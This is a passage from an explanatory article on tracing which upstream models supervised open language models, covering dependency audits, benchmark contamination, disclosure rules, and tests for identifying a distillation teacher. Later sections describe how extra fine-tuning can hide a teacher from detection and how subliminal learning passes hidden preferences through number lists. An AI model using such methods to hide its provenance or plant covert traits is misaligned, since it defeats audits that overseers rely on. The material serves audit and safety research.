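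Olmo 3 has the longest chains. Its base model has 181 known upstream models and datasets, and its longest chain is four hops. The instruction-following version has 409, with a longest chain of eight hops, so post-training more than doubles the number of known dependencies. DR Tulu's developers started from Qwen3-8B, and there is little public record of how Alibaba made that model, so DR Tulu's two hops don't show that its history is simpler.

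Upstream models influence later models mostly through data. The graph has 350 edges for operations on training data and 28 for weight lineage, so a family tree that shows only which models were fine-tuned from which would miss nearly all of this influence.

### How many of the upstream models are proprietary?

Adhikesaven and colleagues count how often each of four large model families directly shaped the training of another model or the making of a dataset.

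| Family | Access | Models and datasets affected | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | open-weight | 167 | 552 |
| Llama | open-weight | 157 | 264 |
| DeepSeek | open-weight | 81 | 162 |
| GPT-4 | proprietary | 65 | 125 |

GPT-4 accounts for about 11% of the edges in this table. The pattern is similar for individual models used to generate, filter, rewrite or judge data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes first with 70 uses, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 43, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 36 and Qwen3-32B with 33. GPT-4.1 comes fifth with 32 and is the only proprietary model in the top five.

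These counts evidently cover the whole graph rather than just the four releases, because the table lists 552 edges for Qwen alone, while the four releases together have at most 382 training edges that lead to models of any kind. The table therefore can't be used to determine what share of Olmo 3's or DR Tulu's supervision was proprietary.

For the four releases themselves, OpenAI and Qwen are the external organisations with the most edges. This count may overstate OpenAI's role as a supervisor, because OpenAI also publishes datasets. For example, GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is listed under OpenAI's name, but using it involves no GPT model.

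The family counts probably understate proprietary influence in a different way, because they include only direct links. If GPT-4 labels the data for a reward model that later filters another dataset, the counts include GPT-4's link to the reward model but not its link to the filtered dataset. The chains also tend to stop at open-weight models whose training data are secret. If Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek is right, some chains that now end at a DeepSeek model should continue to Claude.

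### From Claude to DR Tulu

DR Tulu's link to Claude comes from the 1,000 SFT examples from Scholar QA. Scholar QA collects all its search results first, then plans and writes a report with citations. DR Tulu was meant to search repeatedly as it worked, so Shao and colleagues had to rearrange Scholar QA's records. They used GPT-4.1 to invent a search query for each section of a finished report, then interleaved these queries with the papers cited in that section and the reasoning from Scholar QA's plan, and added the final answer.

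If Claude was running Scholar QA, DR Tulu learned to imitate Claude's planning and reports, along with GPT-4.1's search queries. These examples average about 5,400 words, so they make up 11% of the words in the SFT data but only 6% of the examples. Some of those words may come from retrieved passages that no model wrote.

The evidence for Claude is good but indirect. Shao and colleagues say in their main text that Scholar QA runs on Claude Sonnet, but only when comparing it with DR Tulu. Their appendix describes the 1,000 examples without naming the model behind them. It says they used three teacher models but names only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 when describing how they made the examples, so Claude would be the third.

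Adhikesaven and colleagues inferred the model from Scholar QA's implementation, where they found Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the default. The sample configuration that Singh and colleagues publish with the Scholar QA package specifies Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A default can change between versions, and users can override it. A Claude model very likely wrote these examples, but which one is uncertain. In ModSleuth's graph, a "verified" dependency is one that public documents support, which is weaker evidence than a log of the actual run.

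### From Llama to SmolLM3, and from GPT-4 to SmolLM2

The chain from Llama 3 through FineMath to SmolLM3 is better documented, because a public page describes each step. Llama 3 rated pages for educational value, and FineMath was part of SmolLM3's pretraining data. Llama 3's ratings therefore affected which mathematics pages SmolLM3 was trained on, although SmolLM3 was not trained to imitate text that Llama 3 wrote.

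SmolLM2, the previous model in the series, probably depends indirectly on a proprietary model. Part of its SFT data consists of instructions generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The dataset's code shows that Llama 3.1 8B filtered these instructions, and ModSleuth also found that ArmoRM scored or filtered them. SmolLM2's model card doesn't mention any of this.

Adhikesaven and colleagues describe ArmoRM as a reward model derived from Llama 3, which is true of its weights, but its training ratings came mostly from GPT-4. Together, the two findings connect GPT-4's ratings to SmolLM2 through ArmoRM and the instructions it filtered. An auditor who traced only the weights would find the dependence on Meta but miss the one on OpenAI. The labels matter more for alignment because ArmoRM learned from them which responses to prefer.

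### GPT and Qwen in Olmo 3

Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model family, is about as well documented as any release, but its paper describes the DPO data only in general terms. To find out which models produced the preference pairs, ModSleuth's agents had to read the training script for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. The script lists several datasets whose file names include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, as well as processing steps such as removing duplicates and filtering by topic.

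File names indicate that GPT models helped produce the preference pairs, but not whether a given model wrote the preferred response, the rejected one, or both. If GPT-3.5 wrote mostly rejected responses, DPO taught Olmo 3 to move away from GPT-3.5's style.

In RL, the known judge is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Ai2 names it as a judge in the paper, and the training scripts show it scoring answers to prompts that have no checkable solution. This applies to RL-Zero, a set of Olmo 3 models that Ai2 trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. Skipping SFT did not remove all teacher influence, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrote some of the code that the base model learned from in a late stage of pretraining. The RL-Zero model cards don't mention this.

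Ai2 does pay attention to upstream models. It kept only the reasoning examples from DeepSeek and Qwen in one Nvidia dataset, excluding any that involved Llama, and it rebuilt three other datasets with Qwen in place of the original teacher models. Even so, it did not document the whole chain of upstream models in one place.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, one of the four releases, has a different mix of influences. The reward model for its RL stage started as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B and was then trained on preference data that included human choices, so both affect how it scores responses. Finding this out required the Nemotron paper, the reward model's card and the preference data's card.

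### What ModSleuth can't find

ModSleuth finds only dependencies that someone has documented publicly. If developers used Claude to filter a dataset and never mentioned it, the graph has no edge for it. Adhikesaven and colleagues chose four releases with unusually good documentation, and they expect the gap between known and true dependence to be largest for closed or partly disclosed models. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to open models in general.

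Nobody has a complete list of dependencies for any of the four releases, so nobody can calculate how many ModSleuth missed. It found more than the methods it was compared with, but that doesn't show it found most of them.

Claude models did both the extraction and the checking. The agents ran on Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified the main comparison, and Claude Opus 4.7 verified the larger graph. If Claude models tend to misread a certain kind of sentence, the checker may confirm the extractor's mistake. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest verifying with other model families. The risk seems small when an edge rests on a plain statement, such as a dataset card that names its teacher model, and greater when the edge is inferred from file names or default settings.

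The work shows that a reader who checks only one type of document will miss many dependencies. Of the 9,112 edges, 23.5% had evidence only in training code and 30.5% only in papers and technical reports. Just 7.3% had evidence only in Hugging Face model and dataset cards, which are what most users see. A third had evidence in more than one type of source.

### An audit of datasets alone

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, mapped only datasets. They started with 83 popular post-training datasets and used agents running on GPT-5.1 and Gemini models to trace their sources, producing a graph of 430 datasets and 971 edges. The system discarded any edge whose source was newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and people reviewed the edges that the agents were unsure about.

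The graph is much less useful for finding hidden supervision because it leaves out models. Suppose someone takes the questions from one dataset and has GPT-4 write new answers. The graph connects the old dataset to the new one and labels the edge as distillation, but has no node for GPT-4. ModSleuth, by contrast, reports that the preference data for Tulu 3 contain outputs from OpenAI models, Anthropic models, and at least four open-weight model families.

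The dataset graph shows how often developers reuse old text from proprietary models. FLAN is the general-purpose dataset that others most often build on, with seven direct uses, followed by Alpaca with six and a version of the ShareGPT conversations with five. The last two consist largely of OpenAI output. These counts exclude any use further downstream.

Other results depend heavily on the counting method. *OpenDataArena* (OpenDataArena Team, 2025), an earlier version of the audit from the same laboratory, appeared in December 2025, four months before the later one. Its graph has 70 starting datasets, 411 datasets in all and 941 edges, which makes it nearly the same size as the later graph. But the average depth for general-purpose datasets is 4.83 in the earlier version and 1.05 in the later one. The earlier average probably covers only the starting datasets, and the later one every dataset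 in the graph, most of which have no known sources. Average depth is therefore a poor way to compare audits, and the individual chains are more informative.

### Inherited benchmark questions

Li and colleagues also used their graph to find benchmark questions that had ended up in training data. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,406 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Caco-1.3M, a training dataset with 1.3 million examples, doesn't list Omni-MATH as a source but contains 1,672 of its problems (37.95%). They came through two other datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which contain 79.48% and 57.97% of Omni-MATH, respectively.

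The 37.95% is a share of the benchmark, but the copied problems make up only about 0.1% of the training data, Caco-1.3M. They still make a model's Omni-MATH score hard to interpret, because the model may have been trained on more than a third of the test.

This finding is better supported than most of the edges in either graph because Li and colleagues searched the data for exact matches after the documents pointed to a possible overlap. This was possible because benchmark questions are public and usually stay unchanged when copied. GPT-4's influence on a set of ratings can spread along the same kind of path, but it leaves no fixed text to search for.

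UltraFeedback has an even larger overlap, with 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Developers who train a model on UltraFeedback are therefore using GPT-4's ratings of answers to nearly every question in the benchmark. Such a model could score well on TruthfulQA because it is generally truthful or because it was trained on these particular questions. The matching covered only the questions, so it doesn't show that the training data contain the benchmark's answers.

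Exact matching misses questions that someone has reworded or turned into new exercises, but ModSleuth can help find them by reading documents. It found that Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and also reported the model's score on that benchmark as a main result. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia removed every SFT example that came from code repositories in the benchmark. Some links between training data and benchmarks are normal practice, since many benchmarks come with a separate set of questions for training.

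### What developers have to disclose

The usual documentation formats give developers little reason to name an upstream judge. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), mainly so that developers would report how well a model works for different groups of people and in different conditions. The format includes a section on training data but doesn't require details that developers can't provide. It has no section for models that wrote, filtered or scored the data.

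*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. It includes a question about how a dataset's creators acquired each piece of data, including whether they inferred it from other data. One example it gives is a model's guess at a person's age. GPT-4's ratings would fit under this question, but it doesn't require the creators to name the model.

Hugging Face has standard tags for a model's base model and training datasets, and for whether people or machines annotated a dataset, but the "machine-generated" tag doesn't identify the model used. These tags can capture weight lineage quite well, but weight lineage is the smallest group of edges in ModSleuth's graph.

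California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. They must say whether they used synthetic data generation, which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. They may explain why they needed it, but they don't have to name the model that produced it. Alpaca's data clearly fits this definition because it was generated from a small set of human-written examples, but a judge model's scores hardly fit it.

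California's AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, and whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. They do not have to name a model that served only as a judge. A developer who used UltraFeedback would have to identify where the dataset came from but would not have to mention GPT-4. One who used GPT-5 to discard weak prompts would have to report the filtering but not the model.

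The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers of open-source models must also do this, although the Act exempts most of them from some other documentation duties. In the template's section on synthetic data, providers state whether they created AI-generated data to train the model and which models generated it, so a teacher such as GPT-5 should be listed there.

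The template is less clear about judges, because it covers models that generate data and has no separate entry for models that rate or filter it. A provider would have to name a judge only if the judge's ratings count as synthetic data. Stored preference labels could reasonably count, because developers train on them directly. Scores that an RL run uses once and discards fit the category less well, and a filter that only removes examples fits even less. A provider therefore probably does not have to name a model used only as a live judge or filter.

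Many open post-training projects may not be covered by the EU rule. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Shao and colleagues used about 27,000 GPU-hours for DR Tulu's final RL run, almost certainly far less than a third of the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B. The threshold is a reasonable measure of new capability but a poor way to track supervision, because a small amount of training can determine which behaviours a model tends to produce.

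Adhikesaven and colleagues call for disclosure formats that record each dependency, the evidence for it, and its role. For the 1,000 Scholar QA examples in DR Tulu, that would mean adding one line with the name and version of the model that wrote them.

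## Can a teacher be identified from the trained model alone?

When no document mentions a teacher, the released model is the only public evidence. Providers can search their own usage records for signs of copying, but outsiders can't see those records, so an independent auditor needs a test that works on the model alone.

Tests now exist for identifying the teacher of a model that learned to imitate its teacher's text. Given a short list of candidates that includes the real teacher, the best tests usually pick the right one. They are less reliable at establishing whether any model on the list was a teacher, and researchers designed them for imitated text rather than for a teacher's ratings or filters.

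### What a model calls itself

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* reports that DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. The LessWrong post *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that 36 of 102 models named a different language model at least once. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". *Who do LLMs self-identify as* covered 190 models and found that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

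These answers don't prove distillation, even though Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. Google's Gemini-Pro has also identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, but few people would conclude from this that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's responses.

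Ordinary web text is another possible cause, because it now contains many chatbot conversations and a lot of writing about ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives this kind of explanation for a related error, in which a model offers links or documentation for another company's service. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Distillation would likely produce those names, but so would web text about the best-known companies.

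A model that identifies itself correctly may still have learned from another model's outputs. Ai2 removed responses that mentioned OpenAI from Tulu 3's training data, but Tulu 3 still learned from text generated by GPT-4o. If a model gives the wrong name, that is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove where its training data came from.

### Similar words and similar grammar

A model trained on a teacher's text might produce text that resembles the teacher's. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tested this in *Who Taught You That?* (2025), using versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained each version on one of five open-weight teachers' responses to tasks such as summarizing news articles and answering questions, then tried to identify its teacher.

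Directly comparing the wording of student and teacher barely worked. The similarity scores had an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring how predictable the student's text was to each candidate teacher didn't help either. For Google's Gemma, for example, summaries by its own student were harder to predict than those by other teachers' students.

Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The cat slept soundly" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adverb. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. According to their results table, the classifier was right between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on sequences of one to four words scored between 44% and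 68%, and was slightly ahead on the general instructions from Alpaca. (The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for several datasets.) So word sequences carry information about the teacher, but a simple measure of overlap misses most of it.

Such a classifier may recognise the model a student started from instead of its teacher. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) offers some evidence that a newer system, ATLAS, does not make this mistake. ATLAS identified GPT as the teacher of two students trained on GPT responses, although one started from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B. For released models without a documented teacher, ATLAS shows only which of its candidate families the text most resembles.

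### Comparing a model with an earlier version

The next method compares the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, reasoned that training on a teacher's responses should make that teacher's text more predictable than it was before. An auditor sends the same prompts to every candidate teacher and runs the responses through both the student and the reference. The score for a response is

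score = loss under the reference − loss under the student

The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the response's tokens, which are words or word fragments. A lower loss means the text is more predictable to the model. Suppose the averages for two candidate teachers are as follows.

| Source of the text | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
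| Teacher B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The reference method picks A, because training raised the probability of a typical token from 30% to 41% in A's text, but only from 47% to 50% in B's. An auditor who looked only at the student would pick B, because the student assigns higher probabilities to B's text. The reference does too, perhaps because B's answers are short and plain.

The calculation needs token probabilities from the student and the reference but only text from the candidate teachers, so it suits cases where an open-weight model may have learned from a proprietary one.

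To test the method on models with known teachers, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students. They trained one for each combination of four starting models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) and two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts. They kept the 19 students that had improved on their starting models. The candidates were the three teachers and Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

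The reference method identified the teacher of all 19 students. Raw likelihood, which uses only the student's loss, was right for 28.6% of Llama's students and for none of Qwen's or GPT-OSS's. Zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that raw likelihood is consistently biased towards whichever text is easiest to predict.

Rawat and colleagues also checked that the rankings weren't a fluke of the prompts. For each student they counted the prompts on which the true teacher ranked first. If all four candidates were equally likely to win, the probability of W or more wins in N prompts would be

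p = Σ C(N, w) · (1/4)^w · (3/4)^(N−w), summed from w = W to N

With 200 prompts, winning every time gives a p-value of (1/4)^200, or about 3.9 × 10^−121, the smallest reported. The largest, 3.5 × 10^−71, corresponds to about 170 wins. All 19 results are therefore far beyond chance. But the test shows only that one candidate consistently ranked first, which could also happen if the two models had learned from similar data. It also requires the researchers to name the true teacher in advance, which a real auditor can't do.

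In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers. The auditor doesn't need the original prompts, since programming questions worked almost as well as mathematics questions on students trained only on mathematics. The method was less reliable when the teacher received unusual instructions. When Llama was given a special template that changed its style, the method identified it for only two of four students. That rose to three when the researchers first showed each candidate some of the student's responses, so that the candidate would write in a similar style.

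The method also ranked DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, first among ten candidates for each of seven public models that had learned from it. But when Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, its accuracy fell to zero. Final answers make up only about 6% of the words R1 writes, so the auditor was missing most of what the seven models had imitated.

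This matters for proprietary models that hide their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1. It does not necessarily prevent detection of older chat models such as GPT-4, which answered without hidden reasoning. In the controlled experiment, the method identified Llama 3.3 70B even though that model also supplied no reasoning traces.

### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Picking the highest-scoring candidate assumes that the real teacher is among the candidates. Without that assumption, an auditor has to decide whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead to count as a match. Rawat and colleagues use the gap between the two highest average scores, which is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 in the example above. They declare a match only if the gap is significantly above a cutoff on two sets of prompts and the same candidate leads on both.

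The difficulty is choosing the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.067 gave the right answer in 85.5% of the controlled cases, half of which had the true teacher removed from the list. For the seven public models, the same cutoff gave the right answer in only 53.6% of cases, barely better than guessing at random.

Rawat and colleagues then set the cutoff using some students and tested it on others. They detected the teacher for 13 of the 19 students, including every student of GPT-OSS and Qwen3 but only one of Llama's seven. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 supplied their reasoning and left a strong signal, while Llama's signal was usually too faint to detect. When they set the cutoff without any of the teacher's own students, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.5%, and the method wrongly identified a substitute teacher for five of the 19 students.

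This is a serious weakness for open alignment pipelines, because much of the proprietary text in them came from chat models such as GPT-4o, which seem closer to Llama than to R1. If an auditor already knew that either GPT-4o or Claude had been the teacher, they could probably tell which one it was. Without that knowledge, they might well fail to show that either had been used.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

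Rawat and colleagues applied the method to three well-known models whose teachers, if any, are not public. Their strongest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, is a natural reference. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two in January 2025, ranked first among the candidates by a clear margin on both sets of prompts. The dates and scores are consistent with Alibaba having trained QwQ-32B on R1's responses, though a common source could produce a similar pattern.

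For DeepSeek-R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues also ran a test based on o1's frequent use of special characters, such as typographic bullets. They took o1's responses, replaced each special character with a plain-text code, and measured how much this raised the reference-adjusted loss compared with the original text. The increase was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four students known to have learned from o1.

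The result for R1 was 13 times as large as in known cases, which may mean that the test was measuring something other than o1's influence. The reference for R1 was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, so many differences between the two have nothing to do with o1. The result also depends heavily on the reference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase was 0.83 with one reference and 0.32 with another. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, though the paper presents the finding only as a possibility.

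The results for GPT-OSS are hard to interpret because the test lacked a good reference model. OpenAI had published no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest and o1 ranked low, so the ranking alone would have pointed to two Chinese developers rather than OpenAI, which made both o1 and GPT-OSS. The researchers suggest that o1's hidden reasoning lowered its score, and they call any conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

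### Finding the teacher after further training

Developers often train a model further after it has learned from a teacher, and others may do so after its release. By then, the right reference may no longer be available. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SCOUT, which needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers.

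SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in each candidate's responses and drops the patterns that all candidates use at similar rates. It then measures how far the student's responses are from each candidate's profile and adjusts for how far the other candidates usually are:

Z = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of those distances

Suppose the student is 0.50 from A and 0.45 from B, so it is closer to B in raw distance. If the other candidates average 0.70 from A and 0.47 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases, A's Z is −2.0 and B's is −0.2. The student is unusually close to A, but about as close to B as the other candidates are.

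Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models derived from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten had since gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any new R1 text, and the other two had been trained on more R1 text. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two of everyday conversation.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
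|---|---|---|
| Reference method, with the model from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference method, with the already distilled parent | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' grammar classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

An already distilled parent makes a poor reference because R1's influence is in both models and largely cancels out. SCOUT avoids this problem by not using a reference. It also correctly found no match between R1 and the two original models from before distillation.

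SCOUT was also better at detecting whether a student had a teacher at all. With small students tested immediately after SFT, it detected 18 of 19 teachers on mathematics and 15 of 19 on conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, it never identified another model as the teacher.

In a separate analysis, Jang and colleagues followed 13 public series of models through SFT and then DPO or RL. Four were versions of Ai2's OLMo 2 and OLMoE, which had learned from GPT-4o's text. In all 13, SFT moved the model's grammar towards its known teacher's, and some of that shift remained at every later stage of DPO or RL.

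More SFT on another teacher's responses can hide the original teacher. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 responses from another. After a quarter of that training, or about 200 responses, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36 runs. In another 18 runs, with 1,000 responses each, they removed the second teacher from the list of candidates after training and tested whether SCOUT could identify the first. It did so in six runs, which is what guessing would give. A developer could apparently hide a teacher this way with little extra training, and would do so unintentionally just by switching teachers.

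The teacher is also harder to identify when the candidates include its close relatives. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven students from a list of ten candidates, but of only one student after Jang and colleagues added six other R1-trained models to the list. The reference method, when given the right earlier version, still identified R1 as the teacher of six students.

Jang and colleagues also prove a limit on any test that uses only a model's outputs. Suppose a model has one of two possible training histories, each equally likely. The best achievable accuracy at telling them apart is

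(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of outputs. If TV is 0.2, no test can be right more than 60% of the time, and if the outputs are identical, no test can beat a coin toss. A negative result therefore means only that the current outputs don't reveal a teacher.

### Evidence from weights and from single sentences

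An auditor with the student's weights can use them to generate inputs that help identify the teacher. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, used the weights of a student image classifier to generate artificial images that the student would classify confidently. They gave the same images to each candidate teacher and picked the one whose answers were most similar to the student's. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method chose the right teacher out of four about 81% of the time on average.

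Shi and colleagues tested only image classifiers and image generators, and left language models to future work. They trained students on a mixture of true labels and a teacher's predictions, and varied the weight of each. When the teacher's predictions had less than half the weight, a student could be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model, so detection failed. A proprietary model that supplies only part of an open pipeline's supervision may be similarly hard to detect.

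Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, start from a known teacher and look for its influence within a response. For each sentence the student writes, they compute the average token probability under the teacher, the original student (before distillation) and the distilled student. If all three are close, the sentence is "shared". They attribute a sentence to the teacher if the teacher's probability is well above the original student's, and to the student if it is well below. The remaining sentences are "boosted", meaning that their probabilities were similar under the teacher and the original student but rose after distillation.

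For example, with a cutoff of 0.1, a sentence counts as coming from the teacher if the teacher assigns it a probability of 0.6 and the original student assigns it 0.2. If the teacher and the original student both assign it 0.3 and the distilled student assigns it 0.7, it counts as boosted.

In the reasoning models studied, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning and more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences had mixed effects, and in the smaller models they were more common in wrong answers. So even when a student imitates a teacher directly, part of the change is in how often it does things it could already do.

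This method can't find an unknown proprietary teacher, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's sentences, and proprietary services rarely provide those. A provider could instead add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its model's text that a student may learn. But the provider has to add it before anyone collects the text, and later processing or training can weaken or remove it.

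### Mixed teachers, borrowed styles and ratings

Real pipelines often have several teachers. DR Tulu learned from GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, and very probably from Claude, which likely wrote about 6% of its SFT examples. Rawat and colleagues assume at most one teacher and leave mixtures to future work. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, whose training data included responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that its grammar had become more like that of both. A model can therefore carry two teachers' signatures at once, but the researchers already knew which two to look for. A teacher that wrote only 6% of the examples would presumably be much harder to find.

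A teacher may also have been trained on another model's outputs. If DeepSeek did train R1 on o1's responses, a model that learned from R1 could carry some of o1's traits. Identifying R1 as the teacher would then be correct but would miss the link to OpenAI, while identifying o1 might lead to an accusation against a developer who had never used an OpenAI model. A similar ambiguity arises when one model writes a response and another rewrites it before training, as happens in some open pipelines. Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

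The largest gap is in detecting supervision that the student never imitates, such as a teacher's choices between responses. All the tests on language models described here look for traces of text the teacher wrote. Jang and colleagues studied DPO and RL stages that came after SFT on the teacher's responses, so their results show that a signature survives preference training but not whether preference training can create one. R1 influenced the DPO stage in one of their 12 descendants, but it did so by writing the preferred responses rather than choosing them.

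If a chat model were trained on Llama's responses, with preference labels from ArmoRM, which was itself trained mostly on GPT-4's ratings, these tests would probably identify Llama correctly but miss GPT-4's influence on which responses counted as good. They would probably also miss the influence of models used to filter the training data. Text watermarks wouldn't help identify a judge that returned only a score.

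A judge's ratings might still leave a trace. DPO's built-in reward depends on the log of the ratio between a response's probability after DPO and its probability before. Rawat and colleagues' score is the same log ratio, averaged over tokens, if the reference is the model from just before DPO. An auditor could work out which of two responses DPO had made relatively more likely, ask several candidate judges which one they preferred, and see whose preferences matched DPO's most often. This would be difficult in practice because strong judges probably agree on most pairs, and only the few on which they differ would help tell them apart. The auditor would also need the model from just before DPO, which fully open pipelines often publish but other developers usually don't.

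Ai2's comparison of five judges for Tulu 3 could serve as a trial, because the resulting models differed only in which judge's ratings they learned from. An auditor could check whether each model's preferences match its judge's.

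## Do values and traits pass along with the data?

Identifying a teacher model does not show which of the student's qualities came from it. Suppose a developer trains an open model on GPT-4o's responses and then applies a new alignment method. The finished model may be polite and careful because of the method, because GPT-4o was, or because the base model already tended to be.

Student models clearly pick up a teacher's manner from its text, and reward models keep some of the values of the language models they start from. Traits can also pass through data that seem unrelated to them, but this effect is usually weak or undetectable when the teacher and student have different base models.

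### Style, safety and ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but automatic tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily.

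The models trained on ChatGPT's outputs also learned some of its caution and produced much less toxic text than their base models did. Such a model would look aligned on a toxicity benchmark, but much of that result would be due to OpenAI's work on ChatGPT.

Later work on reasoning models showed that imitation can pass on ability too. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them with long worked reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter student, which had no RL of its own, solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 50% for Alibaba's much larger QwQ-32B-Preview. A reasoning trace contains the steps that a short answer leaves out. The base models had also improved since 2023, so the traces may partly have taught the students to use skills they already had.

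The two results are compatible because DeepSeek's data concentrated on the kinds of problems used in the tests. For alignment, they imply that a student model's polite behavior or good reasoning is not evidence that its own developers produced those traits.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A teacher's text can also carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

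1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example.
2. Have it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. They trained the student on 10,000 number lists and sampled 100 answers to each of 50 questions. The share of answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% before training to up to 39.0% afterwards. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent in open-weight ones. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen than Cloud and colleagues had, but saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

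Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires a teacher and student with the same base model, and supported this with a mathematical argument. In a simplified version, both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. The teacher's outputs on some input then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

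Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's can't be negative, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher on number lists therefore moves it partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for cats, or not in that direction at all. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change to the weights has a different effect in each.

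The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't show how much of the trait the student acquires. It also assumes that the teacher's weights were altered, while the cat-loving teacher was only given an instruction. For that case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

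### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

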